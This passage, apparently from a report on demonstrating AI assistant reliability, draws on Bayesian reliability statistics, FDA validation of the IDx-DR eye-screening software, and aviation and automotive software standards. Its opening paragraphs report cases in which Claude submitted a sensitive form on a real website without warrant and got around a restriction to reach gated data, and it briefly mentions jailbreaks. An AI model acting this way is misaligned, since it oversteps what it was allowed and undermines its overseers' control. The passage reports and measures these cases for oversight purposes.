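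Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four implies a detection rate of at least 47%, with 95% confidence, but only if any unknown incidents are as easy to find as the known ones. Calling this a failure rate of four in 481 million would be misleading, because the transcripts came from tests and training rather than from customers, and many had nothing to do with hacking.

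The result also depends on what counts as a failure. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of less serious behaviour. In some cases, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In others, it got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Before anyone searches the logs, a regulator who wants a rate has to decide whether such cases count as failures.

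### Software that is "proven in use"

Makers of industrial control systems face a similar problem when they want to reuse existing software for a safety function. They may argue that it is "proven in use", meaning it has already run long enough without failing. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, includes guidance on the statistics. It sorts safety functions into four levels. A function that runs continuously may fail dangerously at most once in 100,000 hours at the lowest level and once in 100 million hours at the highest. By the rule of three, demonstrating the highest level takes 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years, which a manufacturer can reach only by adding up the hours of many copies.

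Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, object that many developers simply fill in the hours without checking whether the formula applies. They imagine a customer with logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, who wants to use it at the second-highest level. The rule of three asks for only 30 million hours. Ladkin and Littlewood would still reject the argument unless the customer could show several other things:

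- **Future inputs follow the same distribution as past ones.** Some software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on, and in that mode it no longer performs its safety function. If this combination never occurred in the old use but sometimes occurs in the new one, the software will fail despite its clean record.
- **Someone detected and recorded every failure.** One failure can also hide another.
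- **Nothing unnoticed in the surroundings affects the software.** One developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.
- **Each run is independent of earlier ones.** Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives the example of some nuclear protection systems, which return to the same starting state after every use. An operating system may carry information over from its previous run.

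The statistics don't require exactly the same inputs to occur again, although Ladkin and Littlewood interpret the first condition that strictly. A poll of 1,000 voters can support a conclusion about voters who weren't polled if the pollster chose the 1,000 at random from the same population. Likewise, the assistant's users don't have to repeat old requests, but the mix of requests has to stay the same. Ladkin and Littlewood are right that this is hard to show, and a newly popular jailbreak could have the same effect as the maintenance mode.

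The assistant meets the last condition if every conversation starts afresh, but not if it carries over what a user said the week before. Its monitor misses much of the misbehavior, so the developer has to use the detection-adjusted bound instead of one based on the raw number of conversations.

### Adding what the assessor already believes

The rule of three takes no account of what a regulator knew before looking at the logs. Bayesian methods include that knowledge as a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then update the prior on the evidence. But nobody can justify every detail of a prior, and when failures are rare, those details can determine the answer. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the method fills in the rest of the prior as pessimistically as those beliefs allow.

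Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, apply it to the claim that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who cause about 1.09 per 100 million miles in the United States. The method has four steps:

1. The assessor states a prior confidence *θ* that the car meets an engineering goal *ε*, which is stricter than the claim. In the example, the assessor is 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver.
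2. The car drives *n* miles without a fatal accident.
3. Many priors fit the assessor's belief, and the method chooses the one that gives the least support to the claim. This prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the goal and 10% just above the human rate *p*. A car that only just meets the goal is the least likely of the good cars to have a clean record, and a car barely worse than a human is the most likely of the bad ones to have one.
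4. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior, the confidence after the evidence:

*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

The assessor's confidence reaches 95% after 69 million miles without a fatal accident. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, reaching 95% takes 476 million miles. RAND's method, which doesn't factor in initial confidence, requires 275 million.

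The same formula applies to the assistant. Suppose the engineering goal is one failure in 10 million conversations and the claim is still one failure in a million.

| Prior confidence that the assistant meets the goal | Clean conversations needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 90% | 830,000 |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 10% | 5.7 million |
| 1% | 8.4 million |

The method is conservative only in how it fills in what the assessor left open. The assessor's stated belief can still be far too optimistic, and a regulator who starts with 95% confidence needs no evidence from use. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this prior belief on simulations or on separate checks of simple safety subsystems. For the assistant, it might come from independent tests of a filter that blocks prohibited answers. The developer must not use the same tests both to justify the prior and as new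 evidence.

With full-scale use, the regulator's prior confidence in this claim quickly becomes unimportant. Even if the regulator starts with 1% confidence, about four hours of clean logs are enough with a monitor that catches half of all failures. Prior confidence matters more for stricter claims. For a limit of one in a billion and a goal of one in 10 billion, the developer would need 17 days of clean logs if the regulator starts with 90% confidence and 114 days if it starts with 10%.

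Unlike the rule of three, the method cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, however long the clean record, because the assessor never stated how likely the model was to do better than that goal.

After a failure, the result also depends heavily on the lowest failure rate that the assessor considers possible. Under the least favourable prior, a good assistant would now have this very low rate, so the observed failure looks like strong evidence of a bad one. With 90% prior confidence and one failure, the assistant needs 7.7 million conversations in all if the lowest possible rate is one in a billion, and 21.5 million if it is one in 10^15. Few people could give a good reason for choosing one of these rates over the other.

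### Records that leave out details

Even this pessimistic method can give overly optimistic results when records are incomplete. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a program that checks a self-driving car's planned manoeuvres and can fail by blocking a safe one or allowing a dangerous one. They ask what happens if the log records each failure but not its type.

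The missing detail makes a difference only after a failure, when it can matter a great deal. Suppose the assessor cannot rule out that a good program never blocks a safe manoeuvre, and the log shows that this program blocked one. Under the least favourable prior, that failure proves the program is bad. Confidence in the claim falls to zero, and no amount of later success restores it. An assessor who knew only that some failure had occurred would wrongly conclude that a longer clean record could restore confidence.

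The result is less extreme if the assessor has evidence that even good programs sometimes make both types of mistake. Confidence can then recover, but in one of Salako and Muhammad's cases this takes about a thousand times as many correct decisions as one would estimate from the incomplete log. When the types are unknown, they recommend doing the calculation for every possible combination and using the lowest confidence.

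When the assistant breaks a rule, the developer should log which rule it broke, what the user asked and which version was running, not just "policy violation".

Clustered failures cause a different problem. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for some doubt about whether uses are independent. They find that if the assessor's prior confidence is too low, a growing record of failure-free operation will eventually reduce confidence in the software. This can happen because, when failures come in bursts, a very long clean run may only mean that the software has been in a quiet period. The assistant could have such a period before a jailbreak spreads. Records from many separate weeks are better evidence against this than the same number of conversations from one day.

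### Records from an earlier version

Developers replace their models every few months, so a regulator has to decide how much an old version's record counts as evidence about the new one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) extend conservative Bayesian inference to this case in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor states how confident they are about the relationship between the old and new failure rates, for example that the new rate is no higher than the old one.

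Under such an assumption, old evidence is worth much less than new evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates this for a car that moves from winter to summer driving. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 winter ones raises confidence in the claim from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving adds little. The car does not change in this example, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

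A regulator would have trouble justifying 90% confidence that a new language model is no worse than the one it replaces. Williams and colleagues list rates for nine kinds of prohibited content across three successive model updates, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In 14 of the 27 comparisons, the newer model had the higher rate. Some of the differences are tiny, and users may have changed what they asked. But the rate for extremism rose more than fivefold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and a regulator could not have predicted that from a clean record for the older model.

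Anthropic makes a looser form of the same argument in its August 2026 risk report, claiming that experience with earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in newer ones. It lists as a limitation that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Bad records also count as evidence. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

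The assistant therefore needs a new count after retraining, but the old version's record can help the regulator decide whether to allow a small release.

### Releasing a model in stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that only large-scale use can settle whether a self-driving car is safe enough, but until then the uncertainty is a reason not to allow that use. The same circular problem applies to the assistant. The paper proposes relying on a combination of testing, sound engineering, feedback after release and a good safety culture.

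A staged release limits the harm while evidence accumulates. For example, a developer could make each stage ten times as large as the last and move on only if a monitor that catches half of all failures has found none.

| Stage | Conversations in this stage | Upper bound after a clean stage | Failures in the next stage at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | one in 17,000 | 60 |
| 2 | 1 million | one in 183,000 | 55 |
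| 3 | 10 million | one in 1.9 million | 54 |
| 4 | 100 million | one in 19 million | – |

The last column depends on how fast the release grows. If the next stage is *g* times as large as all earlier stages combined, the bound allows up to 3*g*/*d* failures in it on average. Doubling the total at each step would lower this limit from about 55 failures per step to about six, but going from 100,000 conversations to 100 million would take ten steps instead of three.

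Salako and Muhammad describe a version of this approach, "confidence bootstrapping", that uses conservative Bayesian inference to decide how far each stage may go. The decision depends on how likely the system is to get through the next stage without a failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the lowest value of this probability that is compatible with the assessor's beliefs.

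The early stages of a release are informative only if early users resemble later ones and use the same product. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 was available for general use, while Claude Mythos 5.1, which had looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, was limited to vetted users. A clean record for Mythos 5.1 would not show what would happen if the public used it, because vetted users ask different questions and have more to lose by misusing the model. Attackers may also wait until a model is widely available before they try hard to break it.

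### Who bears the failures

Each failure in the logs has already affected someone. If the monitor catches half of all failures, the assistant will have failed twice, on average, by the time the monitor first catches a failure, and if the monitor catches only 1%, the assistant will have failed 100 times. Better monitoring therefore reduces harm as well as improving the evidence, if the developer promptly stops or repairs the assistant.

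Staging helps most when the developer's claim is badly wrong. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, the monitor has a more than 99% chance of catching at least one failure within the first 100,000 conversations.

The people harmed may never have used the assistant, as when it helps a user write a fraudulent message and a stranger loses money. A regulator can more easily accept this risk when failures are minor and reversible and the victims are compensated. But if the assistant helped someone make a biological weapon even once, the harm could outweigh the value of all the evidence gathered from its use, so the developer needs to make its case on that risk before release.

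## How medical device software is validated

Regulators of medical devices also want most of the evidence before a product reaches the public. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a device, and by September 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500 with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive. One of them, IDx-DR, a program that screens people with diabetes for eye disease, has an unusually complete public record. In April 2018 it became the first AI system that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

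### A detector for one disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors can usually prevent serious loss of sight if they find this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, early enough. To use IDx-DR, staff at a primary care clinic take two photographs of each eye. The software then reports that it has detected more than mild retinopathy, that it has not, or that the photographs are too poor to judge.

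A device's intended use is the purpose, users and conditions for which the regulator approves it. Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes a narrow intended use. Health care providers may use the software only for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and only with one model of camera. The label includes a warning that the software does not test for glaucoma or any other disease.

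The main evidence came from a trial at ten US clinics, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe in detail. It enrolled 900 people and worked as follows:

1. The company fixed the software before the trial. An outside firm then held the software and all the results, and kept the company away from both until the data were final.
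2. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took four hours of training and ran the software on each participant.
3. A certified photographer took more detailed images of the same eyes with a different camera.
4. Three expert readers graded the detailed images by majority vote, without seeing the software's output. Their verdict was the reference diagnosis.
5. Statisticians compared the software's output with the reference, by rules that they had written beforehand.

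The trial's two main measures were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software clears.

| Measure | Target | Rate the trial had to rule out | Correct results | Adjusted estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% or lower | 173 of 198 | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% or lower | 556 of 621 | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

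Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its targets. The estimates did, but the confidence interval for sensitivity includes values well below the 85% target. The trial formally tested only whether sensitivity was above 75%, and it showed that convincingly. A regulator told that a product "met its target" should therefore ask whether the estimate or the confidence bound met it.

The trial also shows a good way to treat missing results. Of the 892 people who completed it, 40 had no usable reference diagnosis, and the software could not judge the photographs of another 33. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results assuming the software had been wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, which was still enough to pass.

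### What the FDA accepted

IDx-DR missed 25 of the 198 people who had the disease. It cleared 581 people, so about one in 23 of them had retinopathy that needed attention. The FDA nevertheless concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. Early detection can save a patient's sight, and taking a photograph does almost no physical harm. Retinopathy also progresses slowly, so a later screening may find what the first one missed. The FDA also expected patients to keep seeing eye specialists as usual.

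The last two arguments are weaker than they look. In a separate study, staff photographed 24 people ten times each, and for 23 of them the software gave the same answer every time. Repeating the test immediately would therefore rarely correct a mistake, and a later screening would help mainly if the disease had become more visible. As for specialists, Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should, which was the reason for developing the software. But for many patients the alternative was no examination, and earlier studies had found that ophthalmologists' average sensitivity was only 33% to 73% against the same standard.

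The FDA attached conditions that apply to every later device of this type. Manufacturers must test performance under the expected conditions of use, give a confidence interval for every measure, and train the people who take the photographs. They must not treat several samples from one patient as independent without a good reason. An AI developer makes the same mistake when it counts 100 answers to one prompt as 100 independent tests.

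### Why a few hundred patients were enough

The size of the trial follows from the error rates that it had to distinguish. Suppose the true sensitivity is 85%, and the company wants an 85% chance of showing that it is above 75%, with a 2.5% risk of passing a device that is no better than 75%. The standard approximation for the number of people with the disease is

*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 1.04 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.85 − 0.75)]² ≈ 149

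The 1.96 comes from the 2.5% risk and the 1.04 from the 85% chance of success. The result matches the trial's plan, which called for 149 people with the disease and 682 without it. The trial needed so few people with the disease because the two sensitivities are ten percentage points apart. If the FDA had instead required that the software miss no more than one case in a million, then by the rule of three the trial would have needed 3 million people with the disease and no misses. About a quarter of the trial's participants had the disease, so the company would have had to screen more than 12 million people.

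Even 149 cases were hard to find. Partway through, the organisers began recruiting people with high blood sugar, who were more likely to have retinopathy, and later corrected the specificity for this. This is the same idea as importance sampling, except that the organisers wanted to find more patients with the disease rather than more mistakes.

The narrow use also kept the trial small. The software answers one question about one kind of photograph, so ten clinics could plausibly represent the conditions in which other clinics would use it. Laboratory data could not represent those conditions. An almost identical version had missed 3% of cases in a laboratory dataset, and the trial's version missed about four times that share in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest this happened because newly trained staff took poorer photographs, the reference images covered more of the retina, and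 the trial was less selective about its patients.

Finally, a reference diagnosis existed. Experts with better images could establish, independently of the software, whether each patient had the disease.

The trial provided much less evidence about the most serious cases. The reference photographs showed sight-threatening retinopathy in 38 participants, and the software detected 37 of them. The 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 86.2% to 99.9%, so the trial could not rule out that the software misses one such patient in eight.

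### Risk management and software failure

A trial measures how often the software gives a wrong answer, but a device can also fail because of a programming error, a broken connection or a confusing screen. Manufacturers commonly use two international standards that cover such failures. AEYE Health cited both in its submission for a rival retinopathy detector, which the FDA cleared in 2022, according to the record kept by Innolitics.

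ISO 14971 sets out how a manufacturer should manage risk. The manufacturer lists the ways the device could cause harm, estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and compares the result with criteria it has written in advance. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer should first change the design, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings. It then weighs the remaining risk against the benefits and updates the analysis with what it learns once the device is in use.

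For IDx-DR, the most important harm is sight loss after a missed diagnosis. Its probability is the chance that the software wrongly clears a patient multiplied by the chance that the patient then loses sight because of the delay. In the trial, the software wrongly cleared 25 of 819 participants, or about 3%. If one in 100 of those patients (an invented figure) lost some sight before the next screening, the risk would be about three in 10,000 patients screened. ISO 14971 sets no limit for this risk. The manufacturer proposes what is acceptable, and the regulator can disagree.

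IEC 62304 covers the software's whole life, from written requirements through design, coding and testing to maintenance. Under the 2006 standard, as amended in 2015, the manufacturer puts software into one of three classes according to the worst injury to which a failure could contribute:

- Class A: no injury.
- Class B: an injury that is not serious.
- Class C: death or serious injury.

A higher class requires more documentation and testing. When choosing the class, the manufacturer has to assume a 100% chance that the software will fail, because engineers have no agreed method for estimating how often a programming error will cause a failure. The manufacturer can justify a lower class by citing safeguards outside the software, such as a nurse who checks the dose, but not by citing a long record of clean tests.

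IEC 61508 takes nearly the opposite approach to industrial control systems, setting maximum rates of dangerous failure per hour. A developer with 3 million clean conversations could not use them to move its software into a lower class under IEC 62304. The cautious assumption in IEC 62304 leads the manufacturer to follow a careful process, but nobody ends up with an estimate of the failure rate. The standard also predates most medical AI and has no rules about training data or how accurate a trained model must be. IDx-DR can work exactly as its programmers intended and still miss 13% of cases, so the process rules could not have replaced the trial.

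The European Union's approach is similar to the FDA's. Its Medical Device Regulation puts most diagnostic software in a class that requires review by a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has approved to do these reviews. The more harm a wrong decision could cause, the higher the class. The manufacturer must provide clinical evidence for the intended use and keep collecting it after the software is on sale. Like the FDA's general rules, the regulation sets no maximum error rate.

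### Test data and later versions

The makers of IDx-DR trained its detectors on more than a million small pieces of retinal images. The trial's participants enrolled only after the company had stopped changing the software, so the training data could not have included their photographs. In draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled device software, the FDA recommends that every manufacturer explain how it kept test data separate from development data. It also recommends reporting results for different groups of patients and planning how to monitor the device after sale.

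Keeping the test data separate is harder for an updated version. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* describes how the FDA cleared an update in 2022. The company ran the new version on images from the 2017 trial and got a sensitivity of 87.7% and a specificity of 90.1%, almost the same as before. Reusing the images was cheap and made the versions easy to compare. But the outside firm had kept the trial data from the company only until the trial ended, so the data were no longer strictly held out. Innolitics also reports that for an earlier update, which changed the user interface, the company supplied software and usability tests but no new clinical data.

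A change of camera led to a new trial. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a successor that works with a cheaper, handheld camera, which takes one image of each eye and covers less of the retina. The researchers tested the new system on new patients at eight clinics in 2023 and registered the endpoints in advance.

To decide which kind of evidence a change needs, the FDA had required a protocol from the start. It specified how large a change had to be before the company must make a new submission. Manufacturers can now go further and ask for approval of future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Such a plan has three parts:

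1. A description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. The method for making and testing each change, including the data and the pass mark.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

For example, a manufacturer could plan to retrain its detector on photographs from a second camera, test it on 500 new patients, and release it without another submission only if the lower confidence bound on sensitivity stays above 80%. The plan would not cover a version that failed this test or one meant to detect a second disease.

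Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the FDA accepted the first of these plans in 2020, before Congress had authorised them. Congress did so in 2022, and the FDA completed its guidance on plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024. The method is attractive for any product that changes often, because the developer commits to a test before knowing the result. It works only if the developer can describe the changes beforehand and passing the test is good evidence that nothing else has become worse.

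### Surveillance and recalls

Once a device is on sale, US manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries it may have caused, usually within 30 days. European manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner in the worst cases, and also collect their own data on how their devices perform.

Incident reports are a poor way to find wrong diagnoses. A patient whom the software wrongly clears has no reason to complain, and may never connect a later loss of sight with the test. The company Harrison.ai states in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) that it has processed more than 16 million medical scans with no serious incidents reported. That record would support an upper confidence bound of about one serious incident in 5 million scans only if people noticed and reported every incident, and nobody knows what share they report.

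In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use. Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* reports the agency's view that manufacturers test many of these devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict how the devices will behave as conditions change.

Few devices have evidence as good as IDx-DR's. In *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) looked for clinical studies of 521 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised. They found no published clinical validation for 226 (43%), and only 22 had been through a randomised trial. Manufacturers may have shown the FDA unpublished data, so the share without any clinical testing could be lower.

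The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes that most AI-enabled devices reach the market as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The manufacturer compares the two devices' intended use, technology and performance, and often needs no new trial in patients. IDx-DR could not take this route because no similar device was on sale.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) followed 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised by late 2024. Sixty of them (6%) accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. So many early recalls suggest that the review before sale missed problems that soon became obvious in use, though they also show that surveillance catches some problems quickly.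 The 6% is not a failure rate, because a recall can concern a minor fault and a faulty device that nobody investigates isn't counted.

### Generative AI in medical devices

IDx-DR has three possible outputs, whereas a generative model can produce any text. In November 2024, the FDA devoted the first meeting of its Digital Health Advisory Committee to generative AI. The committee took no vote, but according to the blog Awesome Capital (2024), it proposed a framework of evaluation before sale, risk management, and monitoring after sale. A second meeting, in November 2025, dealt with the FDA's background paper, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). According to MedTech Dive, experts at that meeting worried about people who seek mental health support from unregulated chatbots, some of which falsely claim to be therapists.

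In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. On its page for the paper, the FDA stresses that this is neither draft nor final guidance. The most detailed account of the paper is Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics helps companies get such devices authorised, so it has an interest in how the FDA decides.

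The FDA would judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Software that advises on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high and software that advises on a cream for poison ivy ranks low, even though both only provide information.

The FDA reasons that nobody tests doctors on every case they might meet. Medical schools and licensing bodies examine a sample of their knowledge and then supervise them in practice, and the FDA is considering something similar for generative devices. A manufacturer would first run a large number of automated tests in up to ten areas. One area is whether the device stays within its intended use when users try to manipulate it or when a long conversation drifts, and a device that refuses too much would also do badly. The manufacturer would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care, using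 one or more of five methods:

- running the device on past patients' data
- running it alongside real care without showing anyone its output
- testing it on actors who play patients
- having clinicians judge its output on real cases
- carrying out a prospective study, in some cases a randomised trial

A language model could act as the grader if it were independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. When a question has no single right answer, the reference could be the consensus of a panel of clinicians. That reference would be more debatable than the fixed diagnosis used in the retinopathy trial.

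The FDA has not said how many tests would be enough or what error rate it would accept. It concedes that some of these studies may be too small to demonstrate effectiveness in the usual way, and it asks how manufacturers should choose sample sizes. Covington notes that the FDA does not say how much evidence each of its risk levels requires. By the time RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, published its report *GenAI*, the FDA had received more than 500 comments, which gave competing advice.

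The FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring after sale. Innolitics argues strongly that it should, because a trial tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring continues as the product and its users change. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive she welcomed the focus on monitoring because standards for it are still looser than they should be, and said vendors do not always keep their products working well. Until those standards improve, monitoring is a weak substitute for premarket evidence. As with a staged release of the assistant, the trade makes most sense when mistakes are mild or easy to reverse.

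Whether the FDA has authorised a generative device depends on what counts as one. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not authorised any. In December 2025, however, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app that gives patients with type 2 diabetes instructions for taking insulin. The company calls it the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model only handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose from a plan set by the patient's doctor. The spokesperson's statement is consistent with the clearance if the FDA regards the fixed algorithm as the device's medical function. This design also simplifies the evidence because engineers can test the dose calculation exhaustively, although the language model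 could still explain a correct dose badly.

Other generative products are in use or in development without full authorisation. Under a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA can choose not to enforce some requirements, including authorisation before sale, while manufacturers collect data from real patients. The FDA announced that it planned to accept up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent. The FDA has also given "breakthrough" status to several products that draft radiology reports, including Harrison.ai's in November 2026. This status gives manufacturers closer contact with the FDA during development but does not permit sale. Harrison.ai's software remains investigational.

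In all these cases the FDA assesses a finished product with a medical purpose, not the underlying model by itself. If the developer in the running example sold a version of its assistant for adjusting insulin doses, it would need authorisation for that version but not for the general assistant, even if thousands of users asked it about insulin every day.

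## How vehicle and aircraft software is validated

Aviation authorities set numerical limits on how often an aircraft's systems may fail dangerously, but they do not ask manufacturers to prove that the software meets those limits. Manufacturers calculate failure rates for the hardware and follow strict development rules for the software. Carmakers do much the same. This approach works less well for driverless cars, which can cause a crash even when no part has broken and the code has no bugs.

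### One failure in a billion hours

Under US and European rules, a failure that would probably destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which the authorities interpret as less than once in a billion flight hours (10^-9 per hour). They derived this limit from past accidents. Airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, so the authorities set a limit of one such accident per 10 million hours for all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided this limit equally among them.

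*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a system at this limit has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini think the limit is reasonable because an airliner has many such systems.

Manufacturers can support a claim of a very low failure rate for hardware. They run many identical parts until some wear out, measure the failure rate, and add spares so that a single failure does no harm. If two control units each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. Separate boxes, wiring and power supplies make it plausible that the units fail independently.

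A second copy of the same program gives no such protection, because it has the same faults. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket lost both its guidance units within a tenth of a second, because they ran identical software that could not handle an unexpectedly large number. The rocket veered off course and broke up. Software does not wear out, so its faults are present from the first day. Its failures seem random only because nobody can predict when an input will trigger one.

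### Development rules for software

Aviation authorities accept DO-178C, a 2011 standard, as a way to show that airborne software is fit for use. The manufacturer gives each program a level based on the worst effect its failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Objectives to meet | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | one in 1 billion | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
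| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | one in 10 million | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, with possible injuries | one in 100,000 | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | one in 1,000 (a guide only) | 26 | No requirement |
| E | None | none | 0 | No requirement |

The hourly limits come from the rules for the whole aircraft, and manufacturers leave out software faults when they calculate whether the aircraft meets those limits. For the software, they must meet the objectives instead. For example, they must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and at the higher levels someone other than the author must do many of the checks.

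To illustrate the last column, suppose a program raises wing panels to slow an aircraft if the wheels are on the ground and either the pilot has armed the panels or the engines are in reverse. One test that raises the panels could exercise every statement. Level B also needs a test in which the panels stay down. Level A needs at least four tests, which together show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself.

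None of this work produces a failure rate, and DO-178C does not assign one to any level. Littlewood and Strigini quote the reason given in an earlier edition of the standard, that no existing method could estimate the probability of software errors with enough confidence. They object that regulators therefore require an extremely low failure rate but accept evidence that cannot demonstrate it.

Investigators have rarely traced an airliner crash to code that departed from its requirements, but the requirements themselves can be wrong. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The software did what Boeing had specified, but Boeing had wrongly assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it in time.

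Carmakers use ISO 26262, which first appeared in 2011 and covers hazards from faults in a car's electronics. The manufacturer rates each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid harm (1 to 3). A table in the standard converts the ratings into an integrity level, and the result is the same as adding them up. A total of 10 gives level D (the strictest), 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Steering that locks at motorway speed is rated 3, 4 and 3, so the steering needs level D. If almost every driver could easily keep control, the last rating would be 1 and the level would be B.

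ISO 26262 limits how often random hardware faults may cause the hazard, to less than once in 100 million hours at level D and less than once in 10 million hours at levels B and C. It sets no rate for software and instead recommends methods for each level. At level D it highly recommends the kind of testing that DO-178C requires at its level A.

The third rating usually depends on a driver being able to react. Nobody in a driverless taxi can take over, so more of its hazards are assigned to the stricter levels. Its software must also handle everything that engineers once left to the driver.

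### Why testing cannot reach these rates

The standard argument that nobody can measure such low failure rates comes from *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli. They consider a system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights, or once every 10 billion hours on average. The table shows how long a test would have to run, on average, before one failure occurred.

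| Copies on test at once | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, so a proper test would take even longer. Butler and Finelli add that these systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

The official limit of 10^-9 failures per hour is ten times less strict than their example. By the rule of three, supporting it with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one copy, or 34 years for 10,000 copies.

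Cheap computing has weakened this part of the argument. Running 100 times faster than real time, 10,000 simulated copies would complete 3 billion hours in about four months. But the simulation would have to reproduce rare combinations of weather, broken sensors and pilot actions about as often as they really occur, and nobody can check its accuracy to one part in a billion.

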